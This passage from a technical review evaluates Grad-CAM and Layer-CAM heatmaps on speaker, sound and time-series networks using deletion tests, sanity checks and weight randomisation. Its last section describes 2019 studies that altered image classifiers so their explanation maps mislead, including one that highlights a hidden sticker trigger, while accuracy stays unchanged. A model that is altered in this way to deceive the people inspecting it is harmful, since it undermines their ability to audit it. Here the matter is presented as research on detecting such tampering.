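P_j is the accuracy at step j, and R_j is the average share of the input masked by that step. The researchers tested plain Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM on a different ResNet34 speaker network, using two-second clips. Higher scores are better.

| Method | First block | Second block | Third block | Last block |
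|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10.14 | 9.40 | 8.90 | 10.12 |
| Layer-CAM | 15.50 | 12.58 | 10.27 | 9.52 |

Layer-CAM scored higher at the first three blocks, and Grad-CAM scored higher at the last. At the third block, however, the two curves are nearly the same when both methods have masked the same share. Layer-CAM has more points above 0.2 there, so its curve extends further and includes more drops, which probably explains its higher score.

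The formula is also flawed because the listed steps start at 2%, so it ignores accuracy lost to the first 2% of masking. Suppose accuracy is 90% without a mask. Masking by one map lowers it to 50% at the 2% step and 40% at 4%, for a score of 0.1/0.02 = 5. Masking by another lowers it to 80% and then 40%, for a score of 0.4/0.02 = 20. The first map gets the lower score even though masking by it removes the important sound sooner. The study also compares the two methods only with each other, not with a random baseline.

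### Masking scores against class discrimination

The same paper contains the example described earlier, in which one second of speaker A is joined to one second of speaker B. Together with the Layer-CAM results, this example shows how differently the two kinds of test can rank a map.

| Map | Share on the left half, explaining A | Share on the left half, explaining B | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|
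| Grad-CAM, first block | 50.36% | 53.29% | 10.14 |
| Grad-CAM, last block | 76.30% | 19.57% | 10.12 |
| Layer-CAM, first block | 51.68% | 46.10% | 15.50 |
| Layer-CAM, last block | 57.66% | 48.18% | 9.52 |

Only the last-block Grad-CAM map clearly moved to the other speaker when the target changed, but its masking score is almost the same as that of the first-block Grad-CAM map, which barely moved. The map with the best masking score also stayed split nearly evenly between the two halves. The shares in each half come from a single pair of speakers, so they are much less certain than the masking scores.

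Xu and colleagues suspect that silence causes the mismatch. Coarse maps from the last block extend into silent parts of the spectrogram, while fine maps from early blocks follow the formants. A mask that lies half on silence removes only about half as much speech as a mask of the same size that lies entirely on speech. The test therefore favours early layers, whether or not their maps depend on the speaker.

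If this is right, a map that shows only loudness might also score well. Nearly all speech carries some information about the speaker, so deleting the loudest points would hurt recognition even if the map were made without using the network. Using such a map as a baseline would show how much of the 15.50 reflects the model.

### Why the two speaker studies can both be right

One study found Layer-CAM clearly superior, while the other preferred Grad-CAM at the last block. They differ partly because the earlier study, which favored Layer-CAM, never tested plain Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, which matters when two people speak. Suppose one filter has an activity of 4 during A's speech and 2 during B's, while another has 1 and 4. For A's score, their average gradients are 1 and −0.5. Grad-CAM gives A's speech a value of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and B's speech 2 − 2 = 0. Without the negative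 gradient, the values are 4 and 2, so B's speech is still half as bright as A's on the heatmap.

The first-block Layer-CAM maps had the best score in one study's deletion test, which removed the highlighted sound, and the worst accuracy in the other study's joined-recording experiment, which kept only that sound. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a thin map over the strongest parts of a voice can score well when the software removes those parts and badly when it keeps nothing else.

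The networks and recordings also differed, so this doesn't prove that the two sets of results would agree under the same conditions. Running plain Grad-CAM on the B–A–B recordings would be the most useful missing experiment.

### Masking tests on time series

Löffler and colleagues compared explanation methods for time series using two kinds of mask. One replaces the individual points with the highest heatmap values, up to 20% of the series, and the other replaces an unbroken stretch around the highest point. Grad-CAM performed above average with the first mask but comparatively poorly with the second.

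They suggest that the important readings are often spread out, so removing one stretch misses many of them. The shape of the maps may also contribute. A stretched Grad-CAM map is smooth, so its top points lie next to each other. Removing them leaves solid gaps that a network can't easily fill from neighbouring readings, while removing the top points of a noisier map leaves scattered gaps. Grad-CAM lost this possible advantage when every method had to remove one solid stretch.

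On one dataset, random maps scored 0.57 on individual points, which the researchers describe as relatively high and take as a sign that the other methods' scores aren't entirely reliable. Networks trained with a little dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave better results on this test than networks trained with two other common techniques, although their accuracy was similar. A masking score therefore depends on the model as well as the map, and it may not carry over to another model.

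### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output towards the input, and redrew the map after each one. A map that stays the same can't reflect what those layers had learned. They also trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy memorised its training pictures but was no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

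Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed when the weights changed and became more fragmented when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

Grad-CAM passes less clearly on one of the paper's measures, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark in two pictures. On a large image network, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed near the top, along with those of the two methods that failed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) attributes Grad-CAM's difficulty in such checks to its low resolution. Coarse maps have few independent values, so two of them can look alike by chance once software has stretched and smoothed them.

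Paissan and colleagues also used SSIM to measure how little Grad-CAM's maps changed when they randomised their sound classifier, so the number alone is weak evidence. But their example maps kept the same appearance too, and a recording offers a simple reason why this might happen. Suppose a sound fills the middle of a clip, and two filters respond only where there is sound:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
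|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Map with trained weights (1 and −0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Map with random weights (0.3 and 0.2) | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

Both maps are bright in the middle and dark at the ends. The peak has moved from cell 2 to cell 3, but a viewer could easily miss the shift, and a similarity measure could easily fail to reflect it.

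When a clip contains only one sound, the heatmap has no other sound to highlight, even if the classifier is randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a related point about photographs, using pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both gave maps that differed visibly from those of a random network, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test. An equivalent test for audio would randomise the classifier, run it on mixtures of two sounds, and measure how much of the map stays on the sound that determines the label.

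*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good map should depend on the model's weights, but argues that methods can fail the randomization tests for other reasons. For example, the original tests ignored whether values were positive or negative, which may have skewed results for methods where the sign matters.

Passing the test proves little on its own. A map of random numbers passes because it changes every time, and random maps scored well in the time-series study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. In the time-series study, Löffler and colleagues report that maps from plain gradients and three other methods consistently changed when they randomised the model's weights, while maps from Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation often did not. They do not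 put plain Grad-CAM in either group.

Another audio test examined audioLIME, which explains a music classifier by switching separated instruments on and off. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) applied the method to ten untrained networks. Over many songs, the explanations favoured instruments at random, as they should for a network that has learned nothing. The paper notes that a single explanation wouldn't have revealed this, because a random one can look reasonable.

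### Networks altered to mislead

The tests described so far assume that nobody has tampered with the model. In 2019, two groups showed that someone with access to an image classifier can change its Grad-CAM maps while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered a VGG-16 network in several ways. One version produced the same heatmap for every picture. Another gave sensible heatmaps unless the picture contained a small sticker, in which case it highlighted the sticker. Every version kept an accuracy of 71.6% on ordinary pictures. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) got a similar result through further training. The manipulation worked across the whole validation set and also affected explanation methods that the training hadn't targeted.

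Such alterations are possible because Grad-CAM is computed from a network's internal activations and gradients, which can differ greatly between networks that give nearly the same outputs. Viering and colleagues stress that this doesn't make Grad-CAM useless for normally trained models. The risk arises when the person who supplies a model has a reason to hide how it works. Both groups worked with images, but Grad-CAM uses the same formula on spectrograms, so a speech detector from an untrusted source could presumably be altered in the same way.

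A deletion test offers some protection against misleading maps. The test relies on the model's outputs, which the alteration hardly changes, so removing the parts a misleading map highlights should have little effect on the score. For the version with the sticker, though, the test would expose the misleading map only if the test pictures included the sticker.
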